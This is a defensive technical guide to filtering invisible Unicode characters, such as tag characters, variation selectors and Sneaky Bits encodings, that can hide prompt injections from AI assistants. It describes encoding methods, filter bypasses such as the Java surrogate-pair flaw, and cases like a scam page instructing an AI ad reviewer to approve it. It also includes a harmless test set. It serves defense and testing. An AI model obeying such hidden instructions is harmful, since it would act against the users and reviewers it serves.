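Rehberger's March 2025 post on Embrace The Red lists measures that fit this procedure. Validating input keeps out characters a field doesn't need, and validating output can catch stolen data as it leaves. Removing invisible characters destroys the hidden message, whatever the encoding. Flagging messages that contain many of them alerts someone to an attempted attack. Unit tests, which are small automatic checks, show when a software update has broken the filter.

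He also suggests limiting the number of tokens, which affects Sneaky Bits most. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) marked documents with invisible characters so that the owners could detect whether someone had trained a model on them. Most of the characters they tested took three or four tokens each in GPT-4o's tokenizer. At four tokens each, the 800 characters that hide a 100-letter sentence would use 3,200 tokens. A limit high enough to allow long emails would still let a short hidden instruction through.

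### List the routes and filter after decoding

Text can enter through typed or pasted messages, links that fill in a prompt, uploaded files, retrieved emails and web pages, tool results, and instruction files such as Skills. It can leave through answers, links, saved files and the requests an agent sends to its tools. Developers are less likely to miss a route if they place one shared filter just before the model and another just after it.

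The filter has to run after any step that decodes the text. When Li and colleagues posted 130 invisible characters on Reddit and LinkedIn, Reddit's page source contained escape codes in place of all 130, and LinkedIn's contained them in place of 105. A filter that searches the source for the characters themselves would miss these codes, and the program that reads the page could then turn them back into invisible characters. Web addresses also have to be decoded before filtering, because they can carry the characters in percent-encoded form.

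A PDF test file can appear clean because its font dropped the invisible characters before they reached the filter. Li and colleagues recovered 20 of the 130 characters from a PDF that used the DejaVuSans font, but the Helvetica version contained only two.

AWS found that a commonly recommended filter for Java programs can create new tag characters while deleting others. Java stores each tag character as two 16-bit halves, called surrogates. An attacker can place a complete pair between the halves of another pair. When the filter deletes the inner pair, the outer halves join to form a new tag character. AWS's replacement repeats the deletion until nothing changes and also deletes stray halves. However, its check for stray halves uses only the last 16 bits of each code point, so it also deletes some legitimate characters, including rare Chinese ones from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF.

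### Remove, replace or flag

Removing invisible characters is suitable for most text sent to a model, because the visible words remain intact. It also destroys evidence, so the application should keep the original text where no model reads it.

Replacement puts a visible note, such as "32 invisible characters removed", where the hidden text was. The note should not include the decoded message or its code points, because the model might then follow an instruction it could not read before.

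Flagging can mean alerting somebody or blocking the message. It works best where invisible characters are rarely needed, as in source code and Skills. AWS offers settings for its Bedrock service that block or detect tag characters but do not clean the text. The settings include five examples of tag characters written as surrogate pairs, but all five decode to variation selectors, so anyone who copies the settings should test them with real tag characters.

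Whatever the choice, invisible characters should be removed from the copy of the text that other security checks examine. Microsoft summarises this as "normalize before you match". If a keyword scanner runs first, it can miss a forbidden word that has an invisible character inside it. A later filter then removes the character and sends the complete word to the model.

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by the security research team Unit 42, describes a scam page selling "military glasses". The page contained instructions for an AI advertisement reviewer to approve it, some with zero-width characters between the letters. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an AI reviewer in actual use.

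### Why a list of known bad characters fails

Sneaky Bits works with any two invisible characters, so a list that misses even two of them fails.

Li and colleagues tested the 235 code points in Unicode's control and format categories and found 130 that had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a CSV file (a plain-text table). A filter that blocked the format category's 97 tag characters and the default Sneaky Bits pair would still leave at least 31 of the 130, enough for 465 different pairs.

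The full number of invisible characters is higher. Variation selectors and private-use characters belong to other categories, so the study did not test them. Li and colleagues also caution that a character may be invisible in one program and visible in another.

The researchers' chatbot tests suggest that ChatGPT used a narrow filter of this kind. DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat repeated all 130 characters when the researchers entered them directly. ChatGPT repeated 32, or 33 when the text came from an uploaded file. Of the 130 characters, 97 were tag characters, which leaves 33 others, so a filter for tag characters would explain nearly the whole result.

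Ordinary data cleaning can't replace a filter. Li and colleagues reproduced six systems for preparing training text, and only one removed any of the invisible characters, of which it caught seven.

### Two broader rules

The Unicode Consortium publishes a data file listing the characters that have the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point. UnicodeFYI's *Default Ignorable* describes them as characters that should produce no visible mark or width by default. They include tag characters, variation selectors, the default Sneaky Bits pair and the zero-width pair that Graves used. A filter built on this list can be updated with each new version of Unicode.

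Unlike the format category, this class includes variation selectors. It does not include private-use characters or the no-break spaces that spammers have long used to break up words.

Another approach is to flag long runs of invisible characters with nothing visible in between. The Welsh flag emoji contains a run of six, and Sneaky Bits uses eight for each letter, so a rule that flags runs of seven or more would accept the emoji but catch even one hidden letter. The rule can cover a wider set of characters than a removal filter, because a few isolated ones don't affect the result. Attackers can evade it by spreading their characters among visible letters, so the filter also needs to count the total in each message.

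| Rule | Tag characters | Variation selectors | Default Sneaky Bits | Other pairs | Legitimate text affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block tag characters | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Three flags |
| Block U+2062 and U+2064 | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Some mathematical text |
| Remove default-ignorable characters, with exceptions | Caught | Caught | Caught | Mostly caught | Depends on the exceptions |
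| Flag runs of seven or more | Missed if short or spread out | Missed if short or spread out | Missed if spread out | Missed if spread out | Little |

For most assistants, the sensible combination is to remove default-ignorable characters, with exceptions, and flag messages that contain long runs or a high total.

### Exceptions for legitimate text

The Welsh flag, which spells "gbwls" in tag characters, has seven code points:

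U+1F3F4 U+E0067 U+E0062 U+E0077 U+E006C U+E0073 U+E007F

Removing every tag character reduces the flags of England, Scotland and Wales to a plain black flag. A filter can safely make an exception for only the complete sequences for England ("gbeng"), Scotland ("gbsct") and Wales. Accepting any tag characters that follow an emoji would be unsafe, because an attacker can attach a message to an emoji.

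The filter can keep a single variation selector after a suitable emoji and remove the rest. Variation selectors also distinguish forms of some Chinese characters, which can matter in personal names. A product that handles such names should accept only recognised combinations of character and selector.

Zero-width joiners and non-joiners control how letters combine in several Indic scripts. UnicodeFYI's *Ignorable par défaut* also lists their uses in Persian, Arabic and emoji. A filter can keep these characters between letters of scripts that need them and remove them between English letters.

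A single direction mark beside Hebrew or Arabic text is normal, but a long series of them is suspicious. Rehberger warns that attackers could use these marks to hide instructions.

Each exception lets an attacker hide a little data. For example, someone could hide binary code in Hindi text by using joiners for 0 and non-joiners for 1. If the filter allows only one of these characters between any two letters, hiding a 100-letter English sentence takes 800 gaps, and the total number of joiners and non-joiners would probably expose it.

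### What Microsoft's rule caught in real email

Microsoft's detection rule for tag characters had misfired on the three flags. After Microsoft excluded them, most of the remaining matches were also harmless. They came from email security systems, mailbox providers and researchers forwarding or testing messages.

Then the phishing campaign that split words such as "funding" pushed daily matches above a million, with a peak of 2.37 million on 26 February 2026. Volume stayed high on weekdays until mid-May. About 96% of the flagged messages came from finance-themed domains.

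The messages Microsoft sampled contained no instructions to an AI assistant, so these figures measure attempts to evade spam filters. They don't rule out attacks on assistants, because a few targeted messages would be easy to miss among millions. The rule also did not cover variation selectors or Sneaky Bits.

Other layers of Microsoft's protection, which did not depend on the tag characters, flagged more than 99% of the messages. They checked the reputation of senders and links, among other things. These checks work well against a campaign that sends millions of similar emails, but they have less information to use when a stranger sends one calendar invitation from a new account.

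Web surveys can also miss instructions encoded in invisible characters. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and confirmed about 15,400 cases. Around 70% were in parts of the page that browsers do not display, such as comments and metadata. A search for ordinary phrases can't find the same words encoded in invisible characters, so the survey doesn't measure how common those encodings are.

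MITRE ATT&CK's entry on invisible Unicode, added in April 2026, mentions AI prompts hidden in emails and documents, but its detection advice concerns scripts and other files that run code. It recommends looking for a high concentration of invisible characters, followed by decoding and then a new process or network connection. This sequence is especially relevant to coding agents. A few hidden characters in a source file may be harmless, but an unexpected network connection soon afterwards deserves investigation.

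### A small test set

A filter test should check the filter's output, not the assistant's reply. The tests below assume a multilingual product that removes invisible characters. The first four hide the harmless word "pear" after a visible "Hello".

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| "pear" in tag characters | "Hello" remains; 4 characters removed |
| "pear" in variation selectors | "Hello" remains; 4 characters removed |
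| "pear" in default Sneaky Bits | "Hello" remains; 32 characters removed |
| "pear" in Sneaky Bits using U+200B and U+200C | "Hello" remains; 32 characters removed |
| "funding" with a tag space after "fun" | Ordinary "funding"; keyword check finds it |
| Welsh flag | All 7 code points remain |
| Red heart emoji with U+FE0F | Unchanged |
| Persian word with a non-joiner | Unchanged |

Testers should send every case through every input route. To test the output filter, they can replace the model with a program that returns the same strings in an answer, a link and a tool request. A Java application also needs a test with nested surrogate pairs.

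Microsoft's PyRIT toolkit can create hidden messages in all three encodings. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* lists 17 encodings for the toolkit's ready-made encoding scan, but tag characters are the only one of the three included.

NVIDIA's scanner, garak, has a test, called a probe, for each encoding. Only the tag-character probe is active by default, so testers have to select the other two. The probes score whether the model decodes and repeats the hidden text, so a model can pass simply because it can't decode the text. For example, AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct passed 254 of 256 tag-character tests, but this doesn't show that anything filtered the characters.

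The code in garak's documentation also differs from the original encodings. Its version of Sneaky Bits drops leading zeros, so each English letter takes seven invisible characters instead of eight, and it uses U+200B for spaces. Its variation-selector code omits Butler's adjustment of 16, so his decoder would read a hidden A as Q. Strange invisible text in a log may come from a garak scan, so it helps to check whether one was run.

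Another garak probe adds invisible characters, look-alike letters and other subtle changes to visible harmful requests, then checks whether the model still refuses them. It helps test whether the application cleans text before running its other safety checks.

### Protection that does not depend on the filter

Even a perfect filter for invisible characters won't catch prompt injections written in ordinary characters. Unit 42 found one in plain view in the footer of a page impersonating a betting site. The scam page with the military glasses contained 24 injection attempts, some of which hid ordinary text by setting its font size to zero or placing it off the screen.

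Khodayari and colleagues tested whether injections from real web pages worked in 5,200 trials on 13 models. Smaller models followed the injections in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to 0.2–1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by keeping the markup that shows where each piece of text came from, though some attacks will still succeed.

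Limiting an assistant's permissions reduces the damage when a hidden instruction gets past the filter. AWS gives the example of an email assistant that summarises a message containing a hidden instruction to delete the whole inbox. An assistant that only summarises email doesn't need permission to delete it. A coding agent that reads issues from strangers can likewise run without access to passwords or private projects.

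When a task requires a risky action, the application should ask the user to confirm it. The confirmation screen must show the exact action and reveal any invisible characters in it, or the user may approve something they cannot see. Frequent requests encourage people to approve without reading, so confirmation is best kept for actions such as sending messages, making payments and running programs.

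Developers also need to block the routes by which data can leave. An application can refuse to open or display links to unapproved websites, and it can limit the agent's network access to approved ones. This would stop an attacker from collecting data through a link to their own server, even if the data were in plain letters that a Unicode filter would ignore. Approved websites need checking too, because an attacker may be able to read data posted to a public page on one of them.
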